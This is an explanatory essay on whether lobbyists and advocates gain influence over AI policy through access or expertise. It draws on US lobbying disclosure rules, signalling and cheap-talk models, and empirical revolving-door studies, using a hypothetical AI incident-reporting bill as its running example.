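# Access or expertise: what gives lobbyists and advocates influence over AI policy

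## What does it mean to sell access or expertise?

Lobbying means trying to shape a government's decisions by communicating with the people who make them. In the United States it is legal and mostly paid work, and spending on federal lobbying was about $5.3 billion in 2025, according to the news and data company Bloomberg Government (2026). Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems now lobby on AI policy, as do groups that fear severe harm from those systems and people who think the fear is overdone. All of them approach officials with some mix of contacts and knowledge, and people were arguing about which of the two produces influence long before the AI industry existed.

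### Who lobbies, and whom they approach

Some lobbyists work in-house for the organisation they represent, and the rest work for hired firms. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) counted about 37,000 lobbyists in the federal filings for 1999 to 2008, roughly 40 percent of them in-house. A common account is that in-house staff watch Congress day to day and call in outside lobbyists when something threatening turns up.

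Trade associations lobby for a whole industry and advocacy groups for a cause. Think tanks publish research and proposals, often without registering as lobbyists. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an annual audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, sampled filings from a range of organisations. Intel, the software company C3.AI and the National Audubon Society filed for themselves, while the American Bankers Association, the National Hockey League and the city of Mesa, Arizona, hired lobbying firms. Business is the largest bloc. *The Business of America Is Lobbying* (2012) attributed to it almost half of the organisations with representation in Washington and roughly 70 percent of the spending, though those figures are now old.

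Lobbyists who approach Congress often deal with members' aides. Hagedorn notes in *Who Has the Ear of Congress?*, a survey of more than 500 current and former congressional staff, that members have given their aides a great deal of authority, including over writing legislation and negotiating policy. Lobbyists also go to the White House and to the agencies that write and enforce rules. GAO estimated that 86 percent of quarterly lobbying reports listed the House, 83 percent listed the Senate and about half listed a federal agency. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) argue that lobbyists have been shifting their attention toward the agencies as Congress's capacity has declined.

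### Access, expertise and connection

Access is the ability to get a policymaker's or senior aide's time and attention. (AI researchers also use "access" to mean permission to run or test a model.) Access to policymakers is scarce because too many people want it. When the Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, published *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014), more than 10,000 organisations a year were paying someone to lobby in Washington. The foundation compared the situation to pushing through a crowd.

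Expertise is knowledge of a policy's subject matter that the policymaker lacks. A lobbyist who explains chip exports to the senator who wrote the export law is therefore not supplying expertise, even if the lobbyist knows a lot.

Suppose a Senate committee is drafting a bill that would make AI developers report every "safety incident" within three days. One developer notices that the draft definition would cover thousands of harmless failures that its staff deliberately provoke during testing, so it hires a lobbyist. If the lobbyist used to work for the committee's chief counsel and only phones the counsel to get the developer's engineers a half-hour meeting, the lobbyist is selling access alone. A lobbyist who knows nobody on the committee but understands testing, and who sends a memo on the flaw to the committee's general inbox, is selling only expertise, and the memo may go unread. A lobbyist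 who gets the meeting and uses it to explain the flaw and offer better wording is selling both.

Some useful knowledge is neither access nor expertise. Lobbyists may know how the process works, such as which subcommittee will rewrite a bill or how late its chair will accept amendments. This knowledge helps clients whatever the subject, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret because a study can easily count it as either access or expertise.

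Researchers can rarely observe access directly, so they measure connections instead. A connection is a prior tie between a lobbyist and a policymaker, such as past employment or donations. It makes access likely but doesn't guarantee it, and it usually comes with other advantages. People who go through the revolving door, the movement between government jobs and lobbying or industry jobs, take knowledge with them as well as contacts. Good Authority's *Relationships, Expertise and the Revolving Door* describes a "constant transfer of experience and expertise and rolodexes and process know-how" out of government. A study that finds former aides do well as lobbyists therefore doesn't show that access is the reason.

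### What the disclosure rules record, and what they miss

Most public data on federal lobbying comes from filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, and researchers can see only what its definitions cover. The U.S. Code defines a lobbyist as someone whom a client pays for services that include more than one "lobbying contact", and who spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. A contact is a communication with a covered official about matters such as legislation, regulations, contracts or nominations. According to the U.S. House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a hired firm must register when its lobbying income from a client passes $3,500 in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists must register when it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter.

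Registrants report every quarter which issues and bills they worked on, which chambers and agencies they contacted, which of their lobbyists were active, and how much money was involved, rounded to the nearest $10,000. A newly listed lobbyist must disclose any covered government post held in the previous 20 years. Twice a year, registrants and individual lobbyists report federal political contributions of $200 or more to a single recipient.

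Lobbying disclosures document money and connections fairly well. They document access poorly, because registrants have to name only the chamber or agency they lobbied, not the official. They don't include what anyone argued.

The statute's exceptions cover some forms of both access and expertise. A request for a meeting is not a lobbying contact, as long as it includes no attempt to influence the official. Neither is testimony to a committee, a published article, a written comment in a public proceeding, or a written answer to an official's request for specific information. A person who only arranges appointments and a person who only writes and testifies can therefore both do influential work without making a lobbying contact in the legal sense. The House guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for the same client. One spends 15 percent of her time for the client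 on lobbying and talks to officials; the other spends 25 percent of his on lobbying but talks to no officials. Neither is legally a lobbyist, because she spends too little of her time lobbying and he makes no contacts, so the firm need not register for that client, whatever its fee.

Other gaps follow from the same definitions:

- A chief executive who flies in to see a senior official shows up only inside the company's expense total, unless lobbying takes a fifth of the executive's time.
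- Most career civil servants, even senior ones, are not covered officials. A company's engineers can brief them without making a lobbying contact.
- Lobbying of state governments and campaigns to stir up the public fall outside the Act. Some organisations may choose to report under tax-law definitions, which do include both, so two organisations' totals may not measure the same thing.

The guidance does recognise that a relationship can give a lobbyist influence. In another of its examples, a former chief of staff waits out the one-year ban on lobbying her old office, then telephones the member she used to serve and asks only about the status of a bill. An ordinary caller could ask that under the exemption for routine requests, but in her case the guidance presumes that the client expects the call to be part of an effort to influence the member.

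GAO can only partly assess how well people follow the rules. It estimated that about 22 percent of quarterly reports, give or take 9 points, may have failed to properly disclose lobbyists' past government posts, which is a problem for any study that uses those posts to measure connection. The law does not require GAO to look for people who never registered or to check whether reports left out any activity. Federal prosecutors in Washington, who enforce the Act, reported no civil or criminal actions against lobbyists for violations in 2025. Nobody has a firm count of unregistered lobbyists, but the Public Affairs Council cites a guess by the researcher Strickland that there might be "thousands" in Washington, counting former congressional staff. A bill before the 119th Congress would treat paid advisers who direct a lobbying contact as having made it, and would cut the time test from 20 to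 10 percent, according to the summary in Congress.wiki's *Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act*.

### Four questions that people run together

"Does access or expertise matter more?" sounds like one question. It is at least four:

1. What do clients pay for?
2. What gets a meeting?
3. What changes a policymaker's mind?
4. What changes policy?

Suppose the developer in the incident-reporting bill example paid the former committee aide three times as much as the engineer who spotted the flaw. That difference is evidence on the first question. But a price depends on scarcity as well as usefulness, so the aide didn't necessarily matter three times as much. Plenty of engineers could have found the flaw, while perhaps five people in Washington could have got the chief counsel on the phone that week. The engineer's explanation might still be the only thing that persuaded the counsel.

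Clients also pay lobbyists to watch an issue and warn them early, so a fee doesn't prove that anyone set out to persuade. The House guidance includes an example of a firm hired only to do this kind of monitoring, which need not register until it makes lobbying contacts or expects to.

Even if the counsel comes away convinced, the definition may stay as it was because the chair has promised it to another senator, or the whole bill may die because it never gets floor time. Policy can also change without anyone being persuaded. The chair might accept the developer's wording to win one more vote while thinking the argument for it is nonsense. A researcher who saw only the final text would credit the argument, and one who saw only the fees would credit the aide, but both could be wrong.

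### Experts, door-openers, or both

*From the Halls of Congress to K Street* (Ban, Palmer and Schneer, 2019) sorts the older theories of lobbying into two groups, one based on information and the other on political connections.

One theory is that lobbyists sell expertise. Legislators vote on far more bills than they can study, and Bertrand and colleagues point out that clients may also lack the time or technical background to work through every bill. A lobbyist who does that work can sell what they learn to the client and share it with the legislator. The theory explains less well why a client with its own engineers would hire an outsider to talk about engineering.

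The second camp thinks lobbyists sell access to politicians. Bertrand and colleagues quote an insider who says that what matters in lobbying is "contacts, contacts, contacts." In their strict version of this view, clients may well pass information to politicians, but the lobbyist is not the source of it. This view easily explains the demand for former aides, but it leaves unclear what a contact consists of. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that a connected lobbyist may be valuable for knowing the politician's constituency deeply or for having earned the politician's trust, neither of which is quite the same as access.

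*Revolving door lobbyists and interest representation* turns the disagreement into a prediction that if clients hire former officials purely for subject knowledge, those lobbyists should serve the same kinds of clients as other lobbyists. By its reasoning, if they serve a wider variety of industries, clients presumably want access. That second inference looks shaky, because a former aide could serve both a bank and a hospital using only knowledge of how the Senate works.

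Another view is that access and expertise are each worth little without the other. A lobbyist who gets a meeting but has nothing useful to say wastes the official's time and makes the next meeting harder to get, while a good memo has no effect if nobody reads it. Dwidar and Thomas make a similar argument about agencies, where a steep learning curve keeps most groups from having much effect. They expect groups that retain former agency officials to do better because those people bring both insider knowledge and connections.

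If access and expertise multiply each other's effect, it makes little sense to ask which matters more in general. But one may be scarcer in a given case, and which one it is will differ between a well-connected company and a small research group. Multiplication is probably too strict a model at the extremes, though. Think tanks sometimes shift a debate through publications alone, and an official may do an old friend a favour without hearing any argument for it.

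### The first survey to ask

*Who You Know versus What You Know* (Salisbury, Johnson and colleagues, 1989), which introduced that phrase to this literature, used data on 776 Washington representatives to examine the common charge that they trade on contacts from earlier government jobs. Just over half had worked in government, twice as many of them in the executive branch as around Congress. In general, the representatives valued what government service had taught them about policy and how decisions get made more than the contacts it had given them.

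*Lawyers and the Structure of Influence in Washington* (Nelson, Heinz and colleagues, 1988) uses the same interviews and describes how they were conducted. The researchers began with 311 organisations active in agriculture, energy, health or labour policy, and asked each to name up to four key representatives on its own staff and up to four outside it. They drew a random sample from those names and interviewed the people selected in 1983 and 1984, mostly face to face and for more than an hour on average. The response rate was 77 percent, which is very good for a survey of busy people with confidential matters to protect.

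The survey's answers are limited as evidence. Lobbyists were judging themselves, and it sounds more respectable to tell a professor that you understand the policy than that you know the chairman. Those with excellent contacts may also take them for granted. Knowledge of the process ranked above contacts along with knowledge of the subject, so the result doesn't clearly favor expertise as defined above. The interviewers also asked what lobbyists found useful in their own work, which doesn't quite match any of the four questions. Officials or clients might have ranked the assets differently. Bertrand and colleagues later looked at roughly what clients paid, and found a more consistent premium for connections than for expertise.

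## Why would a lawmaker believe an expert who has an interest in the outcome?

The committee counsel working on the incident-reporting bill now has two memos. In one, the developer says the draft definition would cover thousands of harmless test failures. In the other, a safety group warns that a narrower definition would let developers hide real accidents. Both know more about AI testing than the counsel does, and either might have made much the same claim even if it were false.

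Economists call statements like these cheap talk, meaning that the speaker can make them without penalty and the listener cannot check them. Ignoring them all would usually be a mistake, because a listener can still learn something from them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that how much the listener can learn depends on how far apart the two sides' goals are.

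### How much one interested expert can credibly say

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses a simple version of their model. The best policy for the lawmaker is a number, t, between 0 and 1, where 0 means no reporting rule and 1 means the strictest rule on offer. The lawmaker thinks every value equally likely. The safety group's expert knows t but wants a rule stricter than t by a fixed amount, b, and the lawmaker knows this. The expert says something and the lawmaker then picks a policy, y. The lawmaker's loss is (y − t)² and the expert's is (y − t − b)², so each wants the policy as close as possible to their own ideal.

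Suppose the bias is 0.1. If the lawmaker took the expert's number at face value, an expert who knew the truth was 0.4 would exaggerate and say 0.5, getting exactly the policy the group wants. If the lawmaker subtracted 0.1 from whatever the expert said, the expert would say 0.6 instead.

A vaguer statement can survive. Suppose the expert says only whether the truth is below or above some cutoff, c. On hearing "below", the lawmaker picks the middle of the lower range, c/2. On hearing "above", the lawmaker picks the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. For the expert to tell the truth on both sides of the cutoff, an expert who sees a truth of exactly c must be indifferent between the two policies. That happens when the expert's ideal policy, c + b, lies halfway between them:

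c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The lawmaker sets the policy at 0.15 if the expert says "below 0.3" and at 0.65 if the expert says "above 0.3". An expert who knows the truth is 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both policies. If the truth is 0.25, the expert wants 0.35 and honestly says "below", because 0.15 is closer than 0.65. A cutoff of 0.5 would fail. The policies would then be 0.25 and 0.75, and an expert who knew the truth was 0.45 would falsely say "above" to get 0.75.

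With no information, the lawmaker would choose 0.5 and have an average squared error of about 0.083. Two crude messages, divided at the 0.3 cutoff, reduce that error to about 0.031. Exaggerating gains the expert nothing on average, because the lawmaker allows for it and the average policy stays at 0.5. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* that both sides in this version of the model prefer more informative communication. They can't have it because the lawmaker knows that the expert would exploit any trust in exact numbers.

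An expert with a smaller bias can credibly send more precise messages. A third message is possible when the bias is below 1/12, and an expert with a bias of 0.05 can credibly distinguish "below 0.13", "between 0.13 and 0.47" and "above 0.47". The two-message cutoff reaches zero at a bias of 0.25, and nothing the expert says is credible at or above that level. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but the theorem is correct and they supplied a sound proof.

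"Below 0.3" is also a more precise message than "above 0.3", and it goes against the safety group's interest. For a developer who wants the rule 0.1 looser, the cutoff moves to 0.7, and the more precise message is "above 0.7", an admission that the rule needs to be very strict. Lawmakers who pay special attention when a company asks for regulation, or when a safety group calls a rule excessive, are acting roughly as the model implies they should, provided they have correctly identified the speaker's interest. A large company, for example, might want a strict rule because its smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply.

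Communication can also fail when it could have succeeded. If the counsel ignores everything lobbyists say, the lobbyists have no reason to choose their words with care, so the counsel is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and Wolitzky notes that every cheap-talk game has one.

The model's single scale also leaves out cases where a group wants Congress to pass either of two bills and doesn't care which. Such a group can credibly say which bill is better because it has nothing to gain from lying about that. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who tells a buyer which of two goods is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. He questions how robust this is, though, since even a slight preference for one of the goods could determine what the seller says.

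### Hearing from the other side

The lawmaker can do much better by also consulting an expert who wants to move the policy in the opposite direction. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second expert to the same setting. Both experts know the truth, and they speak in turn, so the second can respond to the first. In this model, the second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions and never helps if they are biased in the same direction.

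The method is easiest to see in Krishna and Morgan's working paper, *A Model of Expertise* (1999). Suppose the developer wants the rule 0.1 looser than the lawmaker does, and the safety group wants it 0.1 stricter. The developer proposes a number first. The safety group can accept it or propose a higher one, but the lawmaker will consider the new number only if it is at least 0.2 higher.

Suppose the truth is 0.5, so the developer wants 0.4 and the group wants 0.6. If the developer says 0.5, the lowest number the group can counter with is 0.7, which is no closer to 0.6, so the group accepts. If the developer says 0.45 instead, the group counters with 0.65 and gets it. That is further from 0.4 than 0.5 is, so the developer does better to tell the truth.

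This works for any truth below 0.8. Above that, the group's counteroffer would have to be more than 1, and the lawmaker knows the truth can't exceed 1, so the threat isn't credible. The lawmaker learns only that the truth is above 0.8 and picks 0.9. Even so, the average squared error falls from 0.031 with one expert to less than 0.001 with two.

Consulting a second expert who is biased in the same direction as the first can make a decision worse. In one example from Krishna and Morgan's working paper, two experts both want a higher policy than the decision maker does, one by 1/40 and the other by 1/9. Consulting only the less biased expert gives an average squared error of 0.0083. The error rises to 0.0247 in the best equilibrium that uses both experts' advice, because the more biased expert's presence makes the less biased one's statements vaguer too.

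Hearing from experts with opposing biases has limits too. If both experts are extremists, which here means a bias of at least 0.5, the decision maker learns nothing. An extremist can still keep a more moderate opponent honest, but in the working paper's example, only when the extremist speaks first.

The model's results may not fully carry over to a real committee. The strange rule about ignoring small objections is one equilibrium among many, so real lawmakers and experts need not settle on it. The model also assumes that the experts know exactly the same things. Krishna and Morgan acknowledge that real experts don't, so a second ally might bring new facts. But the safety group could punish the developer's shading only because it knew the truth was 0.5. An opponent who doesn't understand the subject, or who never talks to the same lawmaker, can't provide that check.

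### When the expert can prove it

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it, at the other.

A lawmaker can learn much more from a biased expert who can prove their claims. Suppose the right strictness for a developer is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, all equally likely, and the developer can prove which with its test logs. It always wants the loosest rule it can get. If it stayed silent whatever the logs showed, the lawmaker would choose the average, 0.5, so a developer at 0.2 will disclose its logs. Silence then leaves 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, which average 0.6, so a developer at 0.4 will disclose too. That raises the average for silence to 0.7, so a developer at 0.6 also discloses. Only a developer at 0.8 has no reason to disclose, so the lawmaker learns the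 right strictness in every case, however biased the developer is.

The argument depends on the lawmaker knowing that the logs exist. If the developer might never have run the tests, the lawmaker can't tell whether it is silent because its results were bad or because it has none. Someone on the lawmaker's side also has to be able to read the logs, which few congressional offices have the technical staff to do.

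A lobbyist's reputation can partly substitute for proof. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, observe that lying can ruin a lobbyist on Capitol Hill. That threat deters false claims about how a senator plans to vote, which can be checked within days. It is less of a deterrent to false claims about what an AI system might do in three years, because lawmakers vote on the policy long before anyone can check them.

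### A warning the lawmaker cannot check

Suppose a researcher warns a lawmaker that a new AI model could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. The lawmaker can't test the claim and, before the warning, thought there was a 20 percent chance it was true. How much should the warning change that estimate?

How much a lawmaker should believe an expert's warning depends on how often the expert would give it if it were false. A careful expert might warn of a danger 90 percent of the time when it is real and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. If the danger is real in 20 of 100 such situations, the expert would warn in 18 of those and in 8 of the other 80. Of the 26 warnings, 18 would be right, so a warning should raise the lawmaker's belief that the danger is real from 20 percent to about 69 percent.

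Another source might warn 90 percent of the time when the danger is real and 80 percent of the time when it isn't. That source would give 18 correct warnings and 64 false ones, so a warning should raise the lawmaker's belief in the danger to only about 22 percent. Both sources are equally likely to warn of a real danger, and they may use the same words.

The odds after a warning equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two rates. The starting odds are 1 to 4. A warning from the careful source multiplies them by 9, while one from the alarmist multiplies them by only 1.125.

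The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Suppose a company would call its model safe 99 percent of the time when it was safe and 90 percent of the time when it wasn't. If a lawmaker thought there was a 20 percent chance that the model was unsafe, hearing the company call it safe should lower that estimate only to about 18.5 percent. If the company instead admitted that the model was unsafe, the estimate should rise to about 71 percent, because the company would be ten times as likely to say so if it were true than if it were false.

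A second careful source would raise the lawmaker's confidence from 69 percent to about 95 percent if they had investigated separately, but should add nothing if they had only read the first source's report. An open letter with a thousand signatures can therefore count as anything from one opinion to a great many, depending on how the signatories reached their views.

The gap between 69 and 22 percent is a messenger effect, a difference in response when the same claim comes from a different person or organisation. The lawmaker in this example cares only about the substance, and considers the speaker because the speaker's record is the only available evidence of whether the claim is true. So a messenger effect doesn't by itself show that lawmakers ignored the substance, though people often take it that way.

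It doesn't show that the lawmaker was reasoning well, either. Judging a claim by its source works only if the lawmaker has a fair idea of how often each source raises false alarms, and a lawmaker could easily go by party or old friendship instead. A better test is whether the messenger still matters once the lawmaker can check the claim. If two people hand over the same test logs and the lawmaker can read them, it should matter much less who brought them. If the messenger still makes a large difference, that is harder to defend as a way of finding the truth, though a politician may have other reasons to care who is asking, such as how the answer will look to voters.

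### Helping the people who already agree

So far this section has considered lobbyists who try to persuade undecided lawmakers. Hall and Deardorff start from the fact that lobbyists instead spend most of their time with lawmakers who already support them. Studies going back to the 1960s found this, and newer, more systematic research confirms it. It would be strange for clients to pay for this if the purpose of lobbying were to change lawmakers' minds.

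Vote buying doesn't explain lobbyists' influence well either. Hall and Deardorff cite an estimate that farm groups won votes during debate on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by just $180, a price they treat as implausibly low.

"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbying is mainly a subsidy of research, drafting and other labour that lobbyists give to lawmakers who already agree with them. Having much influence on a bill takes work, and a typical lawmaker's office cares about far more issues than it has staff for, while a lobbyist specialises in one or two. The lobbyist's help therefore lets the lawmaker get more done without changing what the lawmaker wants.

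Suppose an office has 100 staff hours and spends 20 of them on AI, and a lobbyist does 10 hours of that AI work for free. The office now has 110 hours in effect and, if its priorities stay the same, will spend 22 of them on AI. The other 8 hours it gained go to other issues. An office that already spends 60 percent of its time on AI would put 6 of the 10 hours into AI, so the lobbyist gets three times as much extra AI work from the ally that already gives AI more of its time.

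Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying works more like a matching grant, because the office has to put in some effort of its own to use the help. For example, a lobbyist brings a good idea for an amendment, and the member tells an aide to set other work aside and develop it with the lobbyist. The office then puts more effort into the lobbyist's issue and sometimes less into others.

Hall and Deardorff do expect persuasion when a lawmaker has only a weak preference, the matter is likely to come to a public vote, and the result is in doubt. That combination is fairly uncommon. But on a new subject, where many members have no settled view, weak preferences might be more common than Hall and Deardorff had in mind.

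The theory also gives a less sinister explanation of access. A lawmaker who wants to pass a bill has good reason to call a friendly expert, and a group with no money for campaigns can still gain access if its work is useful. Hall and Deardorff still see a problem for democracy, in which "representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised." Good research costs money, and business has more money to spend, so lawmakers end up working hardest for the interests that can afford to help them.

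In this theory allies have little reason to deceive each other, which fits Sobel and Crawford's result that closer goals allow more informative talk. But an ally can still get the facts wrong. *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work*, by the commentator cainhillier, applies the theory to AI and argues that lawmakers' offices will adopt technical material from allies without checking it, because checking would take the time the help was meant to save. That is an opinion rather than a finding, but it points to a real weakness. If each side spends its time helping its own allies, the lawmaker who most needs to hear from an opposing expert may be the least likely to.

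### Lobbyists who vouch for their clients

*Lobbyists as Gatekeepers*, by Hirsch, Kang and colleagues, starts from the politician's lack of time. An interest group wants a favour, and the politician doesn't know whether granting it would serve her own aims. She can investigate, but that takes time. A lobbyist who knows the answer can agree to represent the group for a fee or turn it away. If the politician trusts him to turn away groups whose requests wouldn't serve her aims, she can treat his call as evidence that this one would.

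A politician's trust in a lobbyist is worth most to clients with bad requests. A lobbyist who cares only about money will take those clients, and the politician knows it. In the model, he is therefore no more credible than the client would be alone, and he can charge no more than it costs him to make the contact.

A lobbyist who cares about the outcome as well as money does better than one who cares only about money. He might share the politician's ideology, or be a former aide who doesn't want to embarrass an old boss. Suppose the merits of requests run evenly from 0 to 1 and the politician wants to grant only those above 0.6. In the model, the lobbyist who cares only about money takes every request above 0.2. Their average merit is exactly 0.6, so the politician is indifferent between granting and refusing them. A lobbyist with fairly strong loyalties might take only those above 0.4. He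 still accepts some clients whose requests fall below 0.6, because they pay well. But because he turns more people away, his requests average 0.7, so the politician will grant them unless she investigates and finds a bad one, and he can charge more.

Hirsch and colleagues looked for this pattern in filings under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which, unlike the ordinary disclosure law, requires lobbyists for foreign interests to report individual contacts. In data from two Congresses, lobbyists were more likely to contact politicians who shared their politics, and those contacts carried higher fees. But among pairs who were in contact, lobbyists brought fewer clients to politicians whose politics were closer to their own. Someone who was selling access would presumably bring more clients to a political ally. The finding fits selective vouching better, although it is a correlation, and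 lobbying for foreign clients may not resemble lobbying for a software company.

### What each theory predicts

Some of the predictions about payment below are inferences, because neither Sobel and Crawford nor Hall and Deardorff model lobbyists' fees.

| Theory | Whom lobbyists approach | Whom clients pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk (Sobel and Crawford) | Undecided lawmakers whose goals are close enough to allow belief | Experts with a small and well-known bias |
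| Legislative subsidy (Hall and Deardorff) | Strong allies, especially those with power over the bill, and rarely opponents | People who can research, draft and count votes |
| Gatekeeping (Hirsch and colleagues) | Politicians whose outlook the lobbyist shares, on behalf of few clients | People whom the politician trusts to refuse bad requests |

The finding that lobbyists mostly talk to allies is evidence against simple persuasion as the main explanation for their influence. It doesn't help us choose between subsidy and gatekeeping, since both predict it. It is more informative when lawmakers from the other party listen to a lobbyist, which is why Bertrand and colleagues treat that as a sign of expertise.

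Payment is harder to interpret because a group may buy access in order to use its expertise. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) reviews models in which groups compete for a politician's limited time and make campaign contributions to get their information heard.

Clients could likewise be paying the former committee aide more because the aide has the counsel's phone number, because the aide knows how to write an amendment that the committee will accept, or because the counsel believes the aide wouldn't call about nonsense.

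## Are lobbyists paid for whom they know or what they know?

Former congressional aides leave with both contacts and knowledge, so their high earnings as lobbyists can't show whether clients want the contacts or the knowledge. To tell, researchers need a case where one changes and the other stays the same.

### When the old boss leaves

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) looks at lobbyists who used to work for a senator and what happens when that senator leaves office. A lobbyist who once handled the senator's health policy still knows as much about hospitals and how to get an amendment through. If clients were paying only for that knowledge, the senator's departure shouldn't affect what they pay.

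McCrain (2020) reports in *Labor Markets, Policymaking, and Representation in Congress* that a former Senate aide's lobbying revenue fell by 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year, when the senator left office. Bertrand and colleagues put the fall at 20 percent. The first estimate implies that the aide had been bringing in roughly $760,000 a year. Lobbying reports show what a client paid a firm, not the aide's salary, and McCrain notes that studies conventionally credit the full amount to every lobbyist named on the report.

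The result is good evidence that clients pay for something other than knowledge of the subject or of procedure, but it doesn't fully separate connections from knowledge. A former aide also knows what that particular senator will accept and which employers in the state the senator worries about, and this knowledge, like the friendship, loses its value when the senator leaves office. About three-quarters of the revenue also remained after the senator left, and some of that could well be payment for expertise.

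Some lobbyists make the reverse move, leaving a lobbying firm for a government job. The firm loses that person's knowledge but gains a contact in government. In *Lobbyists into Government*, Egerod and McCrain (2023) identified 815 lobbyists from 412 firms who made this move between 2001 and 2020. They compared each firm with similar firms and found that its revenue rose by 36 percent, or roughly $320,000 a year. The rise was about 40 percent when the lobbyist went to Congress and 20 percent when they went to an agency. The extra money came mainly from existing clients.

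This is hard to explain if firms mainly sell expertise, because the expert has just left the firm. But the firm may now hear earlier and more reliably what officials are planning. Egerod and McCrain themselves think clients most want information about a complicated policy environment.

### Following politicians to new committees

Bertrand and colleagues tried to measure connections and expertise across the whole industry, using the federal filings for 1999 to 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had personally donated to the politician's campaign. The median donation was $500.

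Lobbyists' donations to politicians are a rough measure of who knows whom. Bertrand and colleagues found that only 39 percent of 127 lobbyists with relatives in Congress had donated to their own relative. Donations also identified 52 percent of 21 people listed as having close ties to the Republican leader John Boehner, and about 40 percent of the pairs in which a lobbyist had once worked for the politician. The measure therefore misses about half of the strongest ties, or more. It presumably also counts some donors who barely know the recipient, though Bertrand and colleagues found no systematic evidence that lobbyists gave strategically, such as by making more donations to committee chairs or to politicians in close races.

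Bertrand and colleagues measured expertise by how narrowly a lobbyist works. Each lobbying report lists the issues it covers, from a menu of 76. The researchers divided the fee on each report equally among its lobbyists and issues, and called a lobbyist a specialist if at least a quarter of the lobbyist's work, in dollars, was on the same issue in every active year. About a quarter of lobbyists qualified. The researchers also calculated a concentration index by squaring each issue's share of a lobbyist's work and adding the squares. A lobbyist who works on one issue scores 1, and one who splits the work evenly between two scores 0.5. The average was 0.34.

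A lobbyist can work on a narrow range of issues without knowing much about them. By this measure, a former party fundraiser who lobbies only on farm bills is a specialist, but an engineer whose work is spread evenly over energy, defence, transport, trade and taxes is not. It also favours people with short careers, since anyone who appears on only one or two reports will look specialised.

Bertrand and colleagues studied what lobbyists do when a legislator changes committees. Suppose a lobbyist who works on health has donated to a member of a health committee, and the member moves to a defence committee. A lobbyist hired for knowledge of health policy should stay with health, but one hired for a relationship with the member has a reason to start working on defence.

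Lobbyists did tend to follow legislators to new issues. On average, a lobbyist and a legislator who had changed committees shared 0.16 new issues in the next Congress. The overlap was 17 to 77 percent higher if the lobbyist had donated to the legislator before the move. The 77 percent comes from the simplest comparison, and the estimates near 17 percent come from stricter ones that account for lasting differences between lobbyists and between legislators. Even a 77 percent increase adds only about an eighth of an issue per pair, so most lobbyists don't follow any given politician. The pattern also appeared when newly elected members received their first committee seats.

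Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists did not follow legislators of the opposite party, and that non-specialists followed legislators more than specialists did. This suggests that there are at least two kinds of lobbyist, and that a partisan generalist's work depends much more than a specialist's on who holds which seat.

One check by Bertrand and colleagues fits less well. When they defined a connection as past employment instead of a donation, connected pairs were not significantly more likely than others to work on the same issues. They suggest that former aides have other important contacts, or that some of the old ties have weakened. They also became a little more cautious by the time they published, calling connections "central to what lobbyists do" in the abstract of their 2011 draft but "important" in the 2014 article.

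### Specialists from the other party

Bertrand and colleagues' main evidence that expertise matters comes from lobbyists connected to politicians of the other party. In Krishna and Morgan's theory, a listener learns more by consulting experts with opposing biases. A politician who wanted information should therefore be more willing to deal with a lobbyist from the other party if that lobbyist is an expert. A politician who only traded favours would have no obvious reason to care whether the lobbyist was an expert.

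About 17 percent of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a politician belonged to the opposite party. The share was 9 percentage points higher among specialists. This gap appeared in all five Congresses tested and was much larger for Democratic politicians (15 points) than for Republicans (5 points).

The gap is real, but it may not mean that politicians were seeking information. A donation reflects the lobbyist's choice of contacts at least as much as the politician's. Someone who lobbies only on sugar has to deal with whoever sits on the agriculture committees, while a generalist can choose work that involves friends. That difference alone could produce the gap, even if politicians learned nothing from the specialists. Specialists from the other party also made up only 7.6 percent of the lobbyists connected to a typical politician, while non-specialists from the politician's own party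 made up 59.1 percent.

### What a connection adds to the bill

Bertrand and colleagues estimated prices from about 191,000 reports filed by hired lobbying firms. They compared reports from the same year that covered the same issues and listed the same number of lobbyists. Clients paid 8 to 10 percent more when at least one lobbyist was connected to a politician who worked on an issue in the report, and 3 to 5 percent more when at least one specialized in such an issue.

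The average report was worth $63,200, and 8 percent of that is $5,056. Bertrand and colleagues say that a lobbyist typically works on between 23 and 45 reports a year. At 23 reports, a connection is worth 23 × $5,056, or about $116,000 a year. The same arithmetic gives a figure for specialists:

| At least one lobbyist on the report is... | Premium | Extra per average report | Extra over 23 reports |
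|---|---|---|---|
| Connected to a relevant politician | 8–10% | $5,056–$6,320 | $116,000–$145,000 |
| A specialist in a relevant issue | 3–5% | $1,896–$3,160 | $44,000–$73,000 |

The yearly figures are generous because they are based on a busy lobbyist who has a useful connection on every report, with no colleague on the same report who could have supplied one. Everyone in the data, including in-house staff, averaged about five reports a year. At that rate, the lower estimate for a connection is about $25,000 a year.

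The ratio between the two premiums is also less certain than it looks. Random error in measuring a trait usually makes its effect look smaller than it is. Both measures contain plenty of error, and nobody knows which contains more. If working on few issues indicates expertise less reliably than donating indicates friendship, the true gap between the premiums would be smaller than the estimates suggest.

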